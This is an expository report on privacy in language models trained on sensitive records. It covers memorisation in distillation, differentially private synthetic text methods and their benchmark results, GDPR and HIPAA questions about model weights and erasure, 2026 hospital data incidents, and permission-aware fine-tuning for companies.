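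Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that distillation can also increase memorisation. They trained student models on real source sentences paired with a teacher model's translations. The students reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations exactly than models of the same size trained on those originals. The students could also produce a 57% higher share of these exact matches after seeing at most 75% of the source sentence. This happened even though the teacher's output contained only 18.4% of the original translations.

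Both studies found that students memorise less than their teachers, but only the translation study found that they memorise more than ordinary models of their own size. The difference between learning from text and learning from probabilities cannot explain this, because Borkar and colleagues' student memorised less than the ordinary model either way. The task is a more likely explanation. A source sentence limits its possible translations, so a student that translates better will match more of the originals without having memorised them. That could account for the 3.4%, but not easily for the 57%, because part of the source was missing. The translation students also trained from scratch, whereas Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned models already trained on large amounts of text, and neither study isolates the cause.

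In both studies, the students received real text along with the teacher's output. A hospital could do the same by accident if it trained a student on real notes paired with synthetic summaries. The summaries might contain no names, but the student would still train on the notes.

A student can even learn private facts from records it has not seen, if it receives the teacher's full probabilities for other records. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained a GPT-2 teacher to sort 6,000 random number sequences into 1,000 categories. The categories were assigned at random, so the teacher could only memorise them. Students that received the teacher's probabilities for 20%, 50% or 80% of the sequences chose the right category for 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest, respectively, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

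A simpler model shows how this is possible. Suppose a teacher with 1,000 weights has memorised random yes-or-no labels for 1,500 records, and it scores each record with a weighted sum of the record's 1,000 features. Each exact score gives the student one equation about the weights. With scores for 1,200 records, the student has more equations than unknowns, so it can work out all the weights and recover the labels of the 300 records it never saw. The yes-or-no labels alone would not allow this, because random labels for some records give no information about the others.

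Higher temperatures reduced verbatim memorisation in Borkar and colleagues' experiments, but they helped Behrens and Zdeborová's student models recover unseen facts, because they bring out the small differences among unlikely answers. Removing the smallest probabilities weakened this effect. Behrens and Zdeborová used random data, small models and students with the same design as their teachers, so their results show that such leaks are possible but not how common they are. Until someone tests this on real records, a hospital that lets partners distil its model would be safer giving them text than full probabilities.

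## Synthetic text with a differential privacy guarantee

Most of the generators in the last section were trained without differential privacy (DP), so their owners could only search the output for leaks. A generator built with DP guarantees a limit on leakage before anyone inspects the text. That limit is only worth having if the text is still useful, and two tests published in 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether it is.

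### Why the guarantee covers any amount of text

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a generator with DP and then samples notes from it. Let M(D) be the weights that result from training on the dataset D, and let g be the sampling procedure, which reads the weights but never the records. Take any set T of possible synthetic datasets, such as all those containing the name "Vashkevar", and let S be the set of weights from which g produces a member of T. If D′ is the dataset without Vashkevar's note, then

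Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε × Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ

Sampling also uses random numbers, but these don't depend on the records, so the inequality holds for every draw of them and therefore on average. This is called the post-processing property, and it means that the synthetic notes have the same ε and δ as the generator, whether the hospital samples a hundred or a million. So does any model later trained on them. A larger release is more likely to contain the name by coincidence, without her note, so the limit rises too.

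The property no longer applies once someone uses the original records again. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide written mostly by Google researchers, gives the example of using real texts to select the most realistic synthetic ones. That selection needs its own share of the privacy budget, for instance 1 out of a total ε of 10. Deleting synthetic notes because they look too much like real ones also uses the records, since the real notes determine which synthetic ones are removed.

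### Gaps in the guarantee

DP compares fine-tuning with a record to fine-tuning without it, and takes the base model as given. If the base model's developers had already trained it on a leaked copy of Vashkevar's notes, the synthetic text could repeat them however small ε was. In *Harnessing Large-Language Models to Generate Private Synthetic Text* (2023), Kurakin and colleagues used public datasets in place of private ones, so a base model might already have been trained on the test data. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kurakin's team pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model to keep that data out of it. The team also found that a standard set of film reviews overlapped with common web text. Few hospitals could afford to pretrain a model, so most have to rely on what the supplier tells them about its training data.

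Long notes can weaken the guarantee in the same way that patients with many notes do. Developers often split long documents into pieces before training, and if the software clips the gradient of each piece separately, the stated ε applies to each piece rather than to the whole note.

DP does not forbid a synthetic note that closely resembles a real one. In *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose an extra rule to prevent this for infrequent texts. Their method uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A text is infrequent if fewer than t texts in the dataset, itself included, lie within a distance r of it. The rule requires the method to keep all its output away from such texts, except with a small probability. To meet it, the method sorts the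 texts into buckets by meaning and releases noisy averages only for buckets that enough texts share. This protects a patient with a unique history by leaving that history out of the synthetic data.

Some methods use DP for only one of their steps. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) proposes a method in which software masks structured identifiers in each private record and a model writes several more abstract versions of it. The DP noise affects only the choice among these versions, so even a completely random choice would yield a rewrite of a real patient's note, which can still leak private details. The method later compares its output with the private records, without adding noise, and removes the closest matches. The reported ε therefore does not apply to the released text. With one of the generators, membership attacks on the output had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54, which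 is encouraging evidence about those attacks only.

### Private fine-tuning

In private fine-tuning, the developer puts a short label such as "orthopaedic discharge note" before each record and uses DP-SGD to train a model to write the record that follows. Given only a label, the trained model then generates a synthetic record. Kurakin and colleagues used this method on film reviews, business reviews and news articles. They computed the loss only on the record, not the label, and found that LoRA gave better synthetic text than full fine-tuning. Their main test was to train small classifiers on the synthetic text, for example to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

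This method needs access to the model's weights and a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues used batches 16 times as large as in ordinary training and about 5.3 times as many chip-hours. After training, sampling takes no more computing power than usual.

### Private inference

Private inference adds randomness while the model generates text and does not change the weights. The developer divides the private records among many prompts, each with an instruction to produce a similar text. At every position, the model computes next-token probabilities for each prompt. The software limits how much any one prompt can affect the combined result, chooses a token with enough randomness to satisfy DP, and adds that token to all the prompts. A name that only one patient's note makes probable is therefore unlikely to appear.

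With this method, each new token draws on the private records again, so the privacy loss grows with the amount of text generated. Readers can copy and analyse the finished notes without adding to that loss, but the hospital adds to it by generating more. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that 1,000 private records yield about 25 synthetic texts of 200 tokens each at ε = 10. Some versions reduce the loss by using the private prompts only where the resulting predictions differ from a public model's. To protect patients rather than single notes, the developer also has to keep all of a patient's notes in the same prompt.

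### Private evolution

In private evolution, a public model writes a pool of candidate texts without seeing any private record. An embedding model places the candidates and the private records in the same space, and each record adds one vote to the nearest candidate. The software adds noise to the vote counts and keeps the candidates with the highest noisy counts. The public model then writes variations on these, and the process repeats for several rounds.

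The noise needed for one round of voting has a standard deviation of

σ = √(2 × ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

when ε is below 1. With ε = 0.9 and δ = 1 in 100,000, σ is about 5.4. A candidate with 200 votes will still stand out, but nobody can tell a candidate with one vote from a candidate with none. Running several rounds within the same budget requires more noise in each.

This method needs only the ability to send prompts and receive text. However, the developer has to write prompts that describe the private records well without having drawn on them, and the public model must already be able to write that kind of text. Ponomareva and colleagues compare the three methods roughly as follows:

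| | Private fine-tuning | Private inference | Private evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private records | More than 10,000; not advised below 5,000 | About 40 per synthetic text | Can work with fewer than 1,000 |
| Access to the model | Weights | Token probabilities | Text output only |
| Main computing cost | Training with DP | Running many prompts for each text | Repeated rewriting |
| Amount of output | Unlimited, with diminishing returns | Limited by the privacy budget | Usually no more texts than private records |
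| Works on material unfamiliar to the model | Well | Moderately | Poorly |

They recommend private fine-tuning for anyone with enough data and computing power, and private evolution for small datasets or an ε below 1.

### Synthetic text that looks right but has lost the facts

Training a classifier to sort film reviews is a weak test of synthetic text, because current models can do the task without further training. Liu and colleagues therefore built ContinuousBench around facts that the base model could not have learned. One of its two datasets describes the types, sizes and abilities of invented creatures, and the other contains news articles published after the model's training. Each has about 200,000 training records. The main questions are about facts that occur in about 200 records in the creature dataset, or at least 200 in the news dataset.

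The researchers fine-tuned a generator on the records and sampled a synthetic dataset from it. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on the synthetic text and put the questions to it. Using the same base model at both ends meant that a stronger generator could not pass on knowledge of its own. These are the results for the creatures with Gemma 3 4B:

| Training text | Correct answers | Likeness to the real text |
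|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | – |
| Real records | 96.4% | 0.87 |
| Synthetic, no DP | 92.5% | 0.83 |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.86% | 0.73 |

MAUVE, the likeness score, groups texts by their embeddings and compares how the real and synthetic texts are spread across the groups. The score of 0.87 comes from comparing two separate parts of the real dataset, so it is a practical upper limit. With DP, the synthetic text still read much like descriptions of these creatures, but a model trained on it had learned almost nothing about them. The paper's detailed results give 2.92% instead of 3.86%, which does not change the conclusion.

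The discrepancy is larger for the news questions. The main text gives 5.79% at ε = 10 and the detailed results give 19.64%, compared with 14.1% for the untrained model and 65.5% for synthetic text without DP. Even the higher figure is a small gain over the untrained model. Likeness also fell much more for the news, from 0.74 to 0.43, so DP does not always preserve style as well as it did for the creatures.

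When the researchers skipped the synthetic text and fine-tuned the model directly on the real records with DP, it did only slightly better, so the facts were mostly lost in private training, before any sampling. Private evolution, which they tested on the 1-billion-parameter model, scored 0.2% on the creatures, below the untrained model's 1.0%. Its voting can select only from text the public model generates, and the creatures were not in that model's training data.

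Private fine-tuning can teach a model the form of unfamiliar material, but in this test it did not teach the content, so the guide's advice that it works well on such material needs qualifying.

### Guided diffusion

*Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (Pang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result under a stricter guarantee. The method turns each private record into an embedding, groups the embeddings and releases up to 100 noisy group centres per dataset or, for labelled data, per label. Only these centres leave the private environment, so by the post-processing property the privacy guarantee also covers any text generated from them.

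A diffusion language model then writes texts to match each centre, starting each one from a fully masked passage. At every step, the software samples 640 ways of filling in the masked tokens and keeps 32 that are likely and varied. It picks the one whose embedding is nearest the centre, then re-masks the tokens that contribute least to the match and some to which the model assigns low probability. The passage is complete after 448 steps.

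The researchers applied this method to 75,316 abstracts of medical papers at ε = 1 and generated 2,000 synthetic ones. A small BERT model trained on the synthetic abstracts correctly predicted the next token of real, held-out abstracts 32.68% of the time, close to the 34.60% it reached when trained on the real abstracts. When the same diffusion model generated the training text through other private methods, accuracy was 25.45% with private fine-tuning and 22.15% with private evolution.

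The comparison has weaknesses. The abstracts date from 2023, so the diffusion models may have seen them in pretraining. Relaxing the guarantee from ε = 2 to ε = 4 also hardly changed accuracy, which was 32.65% and 32.48% respectively. This could mean that the noise does little harm, or that the score depends little on the private abstracts. Guiding the model with centres computed from other, public medical abstracts would help distinguish these explanations.

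Pang and colleagues also used peer reviews from a 2026 conference, which appeared after the models' release, so that the models could not have seen them before. A classifier trained on the synthetic reviews predicted which of five scores a real review gave. Its macro-F1, an average of its performance on the five scores, was 25% to 29% depending on the diffusion model. Guessing among five equally common scores would give about 20%. Pang and colleagues report no result for training on the real 2026 reviews. In a separate experiment with reviews from 2023, training on text from guided diffusion without any noise gave 39.9% accuracy, compared with 47.8% for real reviews, so some information was lost even without the noise added for privacy.

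### How both results can hold

The older methods did much better on the medical abstracts than on the invented creatures because the two tests measure different things. At ε = 1, earlier implementations scored 31.1% on the abstracts for private fine-tuning of GPT-2 Large and 27.9% for private evolution, not far below the 34.6% for real data. Both kinds of method were close to useless on the creatures. A model can predict many tokens of an abstract from grammar and common medical phrases, but it can't work out an invented creature's weight that way. Guided diffusion would probably also do badly on such questions. With 75,316 abstracts and 100 centres, each centre averages about 750 abstracts, so a detail found in only one of them leaves little trace.

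Dataset size explains much of the rest. In ContinuousBench, each step of private training used a batch of roughly 512 records out of 200,000. Every record in the batch helps teach the general style, but a fact that occurs in 200 records appears on average about once every two batches, while the noise stays the same. Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping makes this worse, because rare names and numbers tend to produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks most.

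DP is meant to suppress a fact found in one record, but not a fact found in 200. If ε is 10 for one record, it is 2,000 for 200 records together, which is effectively no limit. The guarantee would therefore have allowed the models to learn these facts, and they were lost because of a weakness in current methods that better ones might fix. On the news questions, training on private synthetic text began to beat no training only for facts supported by around 600 articles.

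ContinuousBench provides less evidence about facts that occur only once. With DP, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 0.8% of the questions about them, but it answered only 5.0% after training on the real records, so there was little for DP to suppress.

### Rare diseases and company knowledge

A hospital with 50,000 patients would have about 25 with a disease that affects 1 person in 2,000. If 200 records were too few in ContinuousBench, private synthetic notes are unlikely to preserve what those 25 patients' records show about symptoms or treatment. The notes may still mention the disease, because the base model was trained on other text about it. A researcher could then mistake a textbook description for evidence from the hospital's patients. Pooling records from ten similar hospitals would raise the number of patients to 250, which might still be too few. A stricter ε, or a rule like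 the one Bao and colleagues propose, would preserve even less information about these patients, who are also among those most exposed by unprotected models.

Private synthetic notes are better suited to common conditions. They could help to train software that recognises the layout of a discharge summary or sorts notes by department, because thousands of records share the same pattern.

Company knowledge resembles the invented creatures, because the base model has no other source for it. Suppose that 200 of 200,000 support tickets explain that a certain error code on a pump means a faulty seal. Private fine-tuning would probably lose this connection, and private evolution could preserve it only if the public model happened to generate it. DP does not keep the fact secret either, because a guarantee for each ticket gives almost no protection to a fact repeated in 200 of them. Ponomareva and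 colleagues make a similar point about many people pasting the same secret document into a chatbot. A company that wants to hide the fact should remove it before training. If the company is willing to share it, it could put the fact in the generator's prompt.

Before relying on private synthetic text, an organisation could repeat the ContinuousBench test on its own records. It would write questions about facts that occur in 50, 200 or 1,000 records, then compare how well three models answer them: the base model, one trained on the synthetic text and one trained on the real records. The guarantee would not cover the model trained on the real records or any scores computed from those records, so both would have to stay inside the organisation.

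## Privacy law and models trained on personal records

European and US law regulate how hospitals handle patient records, but the main rules predate the language models that hospitals now train on those records. If a model's weights count as personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis to store and share them, and patients may have rights over them. If they don't, most of these duties begin only when the model outputs something about a patient.

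### Whether the weights are personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The regulation does not cover anonymous information, which nobody could link to a person by "means reasonably likely to be used".

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, applied this definition to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that training does not always make personal data anonymous, because the data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that regulators must judge each model separately. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting that person's data from the weights or obtaining it through queries, even accidentally,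 is insignificant.

A model that looks safe on average can therefore still expose individual patients. In the worked audit above, an attacker could have correctly identified 36 people as patients. The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks that developers should test for, so a regulator could cite those 36 cases against the hospital.

The EDPB gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Regulators should consider how distinctive the records are, what else an attacker might know, and how much time and money an attack would take. They may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one, but they should consider the risk that outsiders obtain the model by accident or theft. A model designed to answer questions about named people in its training data can never count as anonymous.

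The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner, a German regional authority, had taken the opposite view five months earlier in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). The Commissioner reasons that a model splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also occur in other words, and stores only numbers that describe how such fragments relate. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, vehicle numbers and exam answers as personal data because they point to a particular person, and the Commissioner argues that tokens and weights do not.

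Hamburg's data protection authority accepts that attackers have made fine-tuned models reproduce training data, but doubts that this changes the legal position. It argues that some matches between a model's output and its training data are coincidences, and that an attacker can't tell which without the training data. The attacks also take skill and money and may be illegal in Germany, so they may not count as means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify someone. The Danish authority shares Hamburg's conclusion and compares a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate results.

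The point about coincidence is sound, since untuned base models also completed many names from the Munich letters. The argument from tokens is weaker, because the characters in a text file also identify nobody on their own, but their order can identify people. A model that reliably continues a patient's details with her diagnosis has kept the equivalent of that order. The EDPB likewise says that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

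The argument about effort is more persuasive for a chatbot trained on the public web than for the family-practice model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested, which often disclosed recorded abortions when prompted with appointment details. Someone using that model could tell that such an answer was probably right without seeing the training data.

The two views have different consequences:

| Situation | EDPB | Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner |
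|---|---|---|
| A hospital stores the weights | The GDPR applies unless the model is anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to storage |
| A patient asks for erasure | The request may affect the model | The request covers only the system's inputs and outputs |
| One organisation trains a model unlawfully and another uses it | The unlawful training may affect the later use | The later use remains lawful |

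Researchers and lawyers are divided too. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model that has memorised personal data may itself be personal data. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying someone, so whether a model contains personal data depends on which prompts are reasonably likely in each use. *Do LLMs actually store data?*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, notes that if extractable data counts, anyone deploying a model would first have to examine its training, which would take considerable effort.

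The Court of Justice has since moved towards judging identifiability from the position of whoever holds the data. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), it held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for the organisation that has the key, but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The case did not concern AI models, but by the same reasoning a model's weights might be personal data for a hospital with a matching patient list and anonymous for a recipient who could not realistically identify the patients.

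In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It also proposed an exception for sensitive data that remains in AI training sets despite developers' efforts to avoid it. That exception would do little to help a hospital that deliberately trains on health records.

The EDPB's opinion does not bind courts, but the EDPB can issue a binding decision if a national authority does not follow the opinion. Even a hospital in Hamburg would therefore be unwise to rely on the view of the Hamburg data protection authority.

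### Evidence that a model is anonymous

The hospital has to prove its claim. The EDPB says that if a regulator cannot confirm from the hospital's documents that the hospital's measures worked, the regulator may find that the hospital has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if no one has extracted a record.

The EDPB advises regulators to look at evidence of what the developer removed from the data, whether training used a method such as differential privacy, and who tested the model, when, how and with what results. Passing a test is evidence of protection only against the attacks the test included. For example, a hospital that searched its model's output for copied names could not use the result to show that the model does not leak diagnoses.

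The list also includes the ratio of training data to parameters, which could count against many fine-tuned models. For example, 10,000 notes of 500 tokens contain 5 million tokens, fewer than the 8.4 million parameters that Hou and colleagues trained with LoRA in Llama 2 7B. Such a model has ample capacity to memorise its training data, though the ratio does not prove that it memorised any.

Output filters may make it less likely that queries reveal personal data, but the EDPB notes that they may not affect someone with direct access to the model. They are therefore weak evidence that personal data is protected if a hospital plans to share the weights.

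A hospital needs a legal basis for training a model on identifiable notes, even if the resulting model is anonymous. Article 9 of the GDPR also prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain research permitted by law. The EDPB's opinion concentrates on legitimate interest, a separate part of the legal test, and does not analyse Article 9. Its discussion of necessity is still relevant. Using personal data is not necessary if a hospital could achieve the same purpose with a model that involves none.

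### De-identification under HIPAA

In the United States, the main health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule applies to healthcare providers, health insurers and companies that handle protected health information for them. The rule does not restrict de-identified information, and the Department of Health and Human Services describes two ways to de-identify information.

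The first, Safe Harbor, is a checklist. The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or the patient's relatives, employers or household members. They include names, medical record numbers, email addresses, all parts of relevant dates except the year, and most geographical details smaller than a state. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify the patient. The invented discharge note would become:

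> Patient: 61. Fell at home. Blood pressure stable. Naltrexone for alcohol dependence. Lives with sister.

Under Safe Harbor, the age can stay in the note because it is under 90, and the mention of the sister can stay because it does not name her. Doctors' names are not on Safe Harbor's list of identifiers, so some of the names that Li and colleagues counted as leaked PHI in the Yale outputs may not be identifiers under the rule.

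The second route, expert determination, relies on a judgement of risk rather than a checklist. Someone with suitable statistical or scientific expertise must conclude that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", and must document the reasons. HHS sets no numerical limit. As an example, it says the combination of year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, whereas the combination of full date of birth, sex and a five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half.

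HHS acknowledges that both routes to de-identification leave some risk. The law accepts a small remaining risk, so de-identified notes do not all become PHI again just because an attack like the one Jiang and colleagues ran on de-identified New York notes is possible.

### When a US hospital may train on patient records

HIPAA has no special permission for training models, so the rules depend on the purpose of the training. A hospital can use PHI without patients' authorisation for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include improving its own services. Training a model to draft follow-up plans for its own doctors may fit that category. Research usually requires each patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. The hospital can also de-identify the records first, and the Privacy Rule then no longer restricts their use.

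An outside company that trains a model on PHI for the hospital is normally a business associate. It needs a contract with the hospital and cannot use the records however it likes. According to HHS, it may de-identify them only if the contract allows this. That permission matters because the company might then use the de-identified notes to train products for other customers.

HHS proposed changes to its security rules in *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). It states that HIPAA already protects electronic PHI in AI training data, "prediction models" and algorithm data that a regulated organisation holds for its healthcare functions. It also warns that training on patient data could lead to unlawful disclosures. A hospital's risk analysis must cover how much PHI an AI tool uses and who receives its output. Under the proposed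 changes, the hospital would also have to keep a written inventory that includes software trained on PHI.

This is HHS's interpretation of existing law, not a new regulation, and it leaves open when weights contain PHI. Under HIPAA's general definition, health information is identifiable if there is a reasonable basis to believe it could identify someone. If an audit extracts a patient's name and diagnosis, the hospital has such a basis and should protect the weights as it protects the notes. A model that produces only common names and standard findings is harder to classify, because its output may not come from any patient's record.

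### Synthetic notes

Neither the GDPR nor HIPAA exempts text merely because a model wrote it. It still matters whether the text could identify patients, and that depends partly on how the text was generated.

To judge whether a dataset is anonymous, the EDPB refers regulators to three older criteria: whether someone can single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about them. If a dataset fails any of these, regulators should examine the risk of identification more closely. A rewritten version of Ottoline Vashkevar's note would probably fail because it preserves her medical history. A note sampled from a fine-tuned generator is more likely to pass.

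Safe Harbor is hard to apply to synthetic text because software that finds names cannot distinguish invented names, which do not identify any patient, from memorised ones. The hospital could remove every name and date, or replace them with new ones generated without using the records. Expert determination suits synthetic text better because the expert assesses the chance of identification directly.

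Differential privacy (DP) can support that judgement. Suppose the hospital trains its generator with ε = 1 for each patient and δ = 1 in 100,000. If an outsider would guess the surname "Vashkevar" once in 100 million attempts, the limit described by Che and colleagues puts the chance of extracting it with one guess at

e¹ × 1/100,000,000 + 1/100,000 ≈ 1 in 100,000

Almost all of this risk comes from δ, so δ is worth reporting alongside ε. An expert might well call the risk very small, provided the guarantee covers all her notes together and the base model had not already learned her name.

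The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) names differential privacy as a method that regulators should look for, but does not specify an acceptable value of ε. A strong compliance file would therefore combine a differential privacy guarantee for each patient with tests against held-out patients.

### Erasure once a record has shaped the weights

Article 17 of the GDPR allows people to have their data erased in certain circumstances, for example if an organisation processed it unlawfully or relied on consent that they have withdrawn. Exceptions include research that erasure would seriously impair and some public health work. HIPAA lets patients see their records and request corrections, but gives them no general right to have records deleted.

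Deleting Vashkevar's note from the hospital's files may be enough if the model is anonymous. Otherwise, the note's influence on the weights also has to be addressed. The surest remedy is to discard the fine-tuned model and train a new one from the base model without her records. Unlearning takes less compute, but evidence that suppressed text can return after further training makes it a weak basis for telling a patient that her data is gone.

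Deleting the original note also makes it harder to check the result, because an auditor needs to know what to look for. The hospital should run its tests before it deletes the note and keep only what it needs to show that it complied.

The EDPB says that regulators can order the erasure of unlawfully processed records and, if no lesser measure is possible, of the whole training dataset or the model itself. Any order must be proportionate, so regulators may consider technical feasibility, cost and whether retraining would solve the problem. A hospital that used LoRA could find it hard to argue that retraining is too expensive, since it can keep the base model and replace only the small added matrices. A company that trained a large model from scratch would have a stronger case.

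US regulators have required companies to delete models. In 2021, a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built from data it had allegedly collected from children without parental consent. Neither case concerned a language model, and the FTC's general powers usually do not extend to non-profit hospitals. But the settlements show that a regulator may decide a company should not keep a model trained on improperly obtained data.

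### What hospitals reported in 2026

The evidence of leakage from fine-tuned clinical models in the sections above comes from researchers' audits. Three notices from US medical institutions in 2026 are about people putting patient data into AI tools, which is a different problem.

An employee at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center uploaded a spreadsheet to a public AI tool the hospital had not approved. Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*, reports that the hospital notified 3,182 patients. According to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), the file may have contained names, treatment dates, record numbers and medications. The hospital told the employee to delete the file and conversation, and asked the AI company to delete the information.

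Weill Cornell Medicine announced on 5 November that people had entered patient information into AI tools for radiology research without patients' permission and against its policies. Stempniak (2026) reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that the data included diagnoses, dates and medical record numbers but not patients' names. Removing names alone would not satisfy Safe Harbor, which also requires removing record numbers and dates of service. Weill Cornell suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access.

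Such mistakes can happen even in approved studies. Loma Linda University Health (2026) reported that someone had accidentally uploaded a file to an outside AI platform during a study that its review board had approved. The file may have contained record numbers, dates of birth and details of orthopaedic care.

In all three cases, the disclosure happened when the data was uploaded. If a provider later trained a model on the data, deleting the uploaded file would not remove the data's influence from the model's weights.

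HHS states in the Federal Register that generative AI tools have output names and personal information from their training data, but it does not describe a case involving a hospital's fine-tuned model. Hospitals may also find such leaks harder to notice than uploads of patient records to a chatbot, because an upload can leave a file and a chat history, while a model that completes a patient's note correctly may appear to be working. The incidents that hospitals report are therefore a poor guide to how often models leak.

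### A hospital shares its model with a university

Suppose a hospital in the EU fine-tunes a model on 10,000 discharge notes, including Vashkevar's, and a university asks for the weights to study how doctors plan follow-up care. The hospital runs the audit described earlier and then reads the matching outputs. In a few, the model gives a patient's name and diagnosis that were not in the prompt and that the base model does not produce.

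Under the EDPB's test, the hospital could hardly call this model anonymous. Sending the weights would therefore mean sharing health data, for which the hospital would need a legal basis and an Article 9 exception. If the university decides how to use the model in its own research, it has its own duties under the GDPR. It should check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found the training unlawful. The EDPB expects more detailed checks when the risks to patients are higher.

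If the hospital instead kept the weights and only let the researchers send prompts, the model would still contain personal data, but the researchers would have fewer ways to extract it. Alternatively, the hospital could train a new version with patient-level differential privacy and test it again. If that version is anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to the university's use of the model itself, even if the original training had been unlawful. A regulator could still act against the hospital over the training.

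The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's view would simplify the transfer. The university could store the weights without processing personal data, and it would not be responsible for any unlawful training by the hospital. It would still have to deal with personal data in prompts and outputs, and the Commissioner advises organisations to guard against extraction anyway.

A US hospital would face different choices. A university doing its own research is not normally the hospital's business associate, so a vendor contract would not be enough. If the weights contain PHI, the hospital would generally need patients' authorisation or a waiver from a review board. It could also ask an expert to assess the risk of re-identification, with the university as the expected recipient, but an expert who had seen this audit would find it hard to conclude that the risk was very small. De-identifying the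 notes and training a new model on them would be more practical.

If Vashkevar later makes a valid erasure request to the EU hospital, the hospital may need to do more than delete its own copy of the model. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation to tell recipients of the data about an erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The hospital should therefore record which version it sent, and its agreement with the university should specify who will delete or replace the weights and whether the university may pass them on.

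## Company records, trade secrets and copyright

A company's file system usually records who may open each document. For example, six people may have access to the payroll file, and everyone to the holiday policy. Fine-tuning does not preserve these permissions. All the documents change the same weights, so a salesperson and the head of personnel get their answers from the same model. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn that such a model "effectively flattens internal data silos". An employee with a valid login may therefore learn a secret when only asking for help with an email.

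Differential privacy with a guarantee for each document would do little to protect a secret such as a planned takeover, which may come up in hundreds of emails.

### Matching the model to its users

Bhatt and colleagues propose that a company give someone a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training data. If an administrator names the intended users, the software selects the documents that all of them can open. Otherwise, the researchers suggest looking for the group of users and documents with the most permitted user-document pairs.

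Suppose a company has 500 staff and 1,000 documents. Everyone can read 400 of the documents, and the 40 engineers can read 900. A model for all staff would cover 500 × 400 = 200,000 user-document pairs, and a model for the engineers would cover 40 × 900 = 36,000. The software would choose the model for all staff, which leaves out the 500 documents that only engineers can read. Those documents may well be the reason the company wanted to fine-tune a model, so an administrator would do better to name the users.

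The rule also depends on permissions being set correctly. If someone has shared a salary review with the whole company by mistake, the software will treat it as suitable for everyone's model, and a file that nobody had noticed could start to influence answers.

Training a separate model for each department follows the rule but gives each model less training data. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2024), in *DOMBA*, measured the effect with a 117-million-parameter model and 10,829 recipes in ten categories, which stood in for departments. On unseen recipes from their own category, the separate models had a perplexity of 27.87, compared with 15.61 for one model trained on all ten categories (lower is better). The gap would probably be smaller for a larger modern model, because its pretraining data would have included more about cooking.

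DOMBA is the forerunner of the two-model method described earlier, which takes the lower of two models' scores for each token. It reached a perplexity of 16.85 on the same recipes. An attack that tried to tell one category's special ingredients from ordinary ones had an AUC of 0.54 against DOMBA, compared with 0.81 against the single model. DOMBA also needs each secret to stay in one half of the data, but in a real company the personnel and legal departments may both have files on the same dismissal.

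LoRA makes it easier to keep a separate model for each department, since each needs only its own small matrices. Employees who belong to several groups complicate this. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) compared three solutions: running several sets of matrices together and averaging their effects, merging them into one set, and training a new set on the groups' combined records. The paper measured how far word-for-word accuracy fell when the model answered questions about one group's records using the matrices of a group without access to those records. For Llama 3.1 8B on short factual questions, with access to two groups, accuracy fell by 0.20 for averaging, 0.18 for merging and 0.59 for training on the combined records.

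A large drop is desirable here, because it shows that the right matrices contain information the wrong ones lack. The small drops show that averaging and merging lost much of what the model had learned. They don't indicate a leak, since no set of matrices was trained on records its users could not see. Training on combined records avoids that loss, but ten groups could in theory require 1,023 sets of matrices. *Permit* (2026) raises the same objection to separate modules. Jayaraman and colleagues also tried enforcing the permissions through instructions in the prompt, which did not work.

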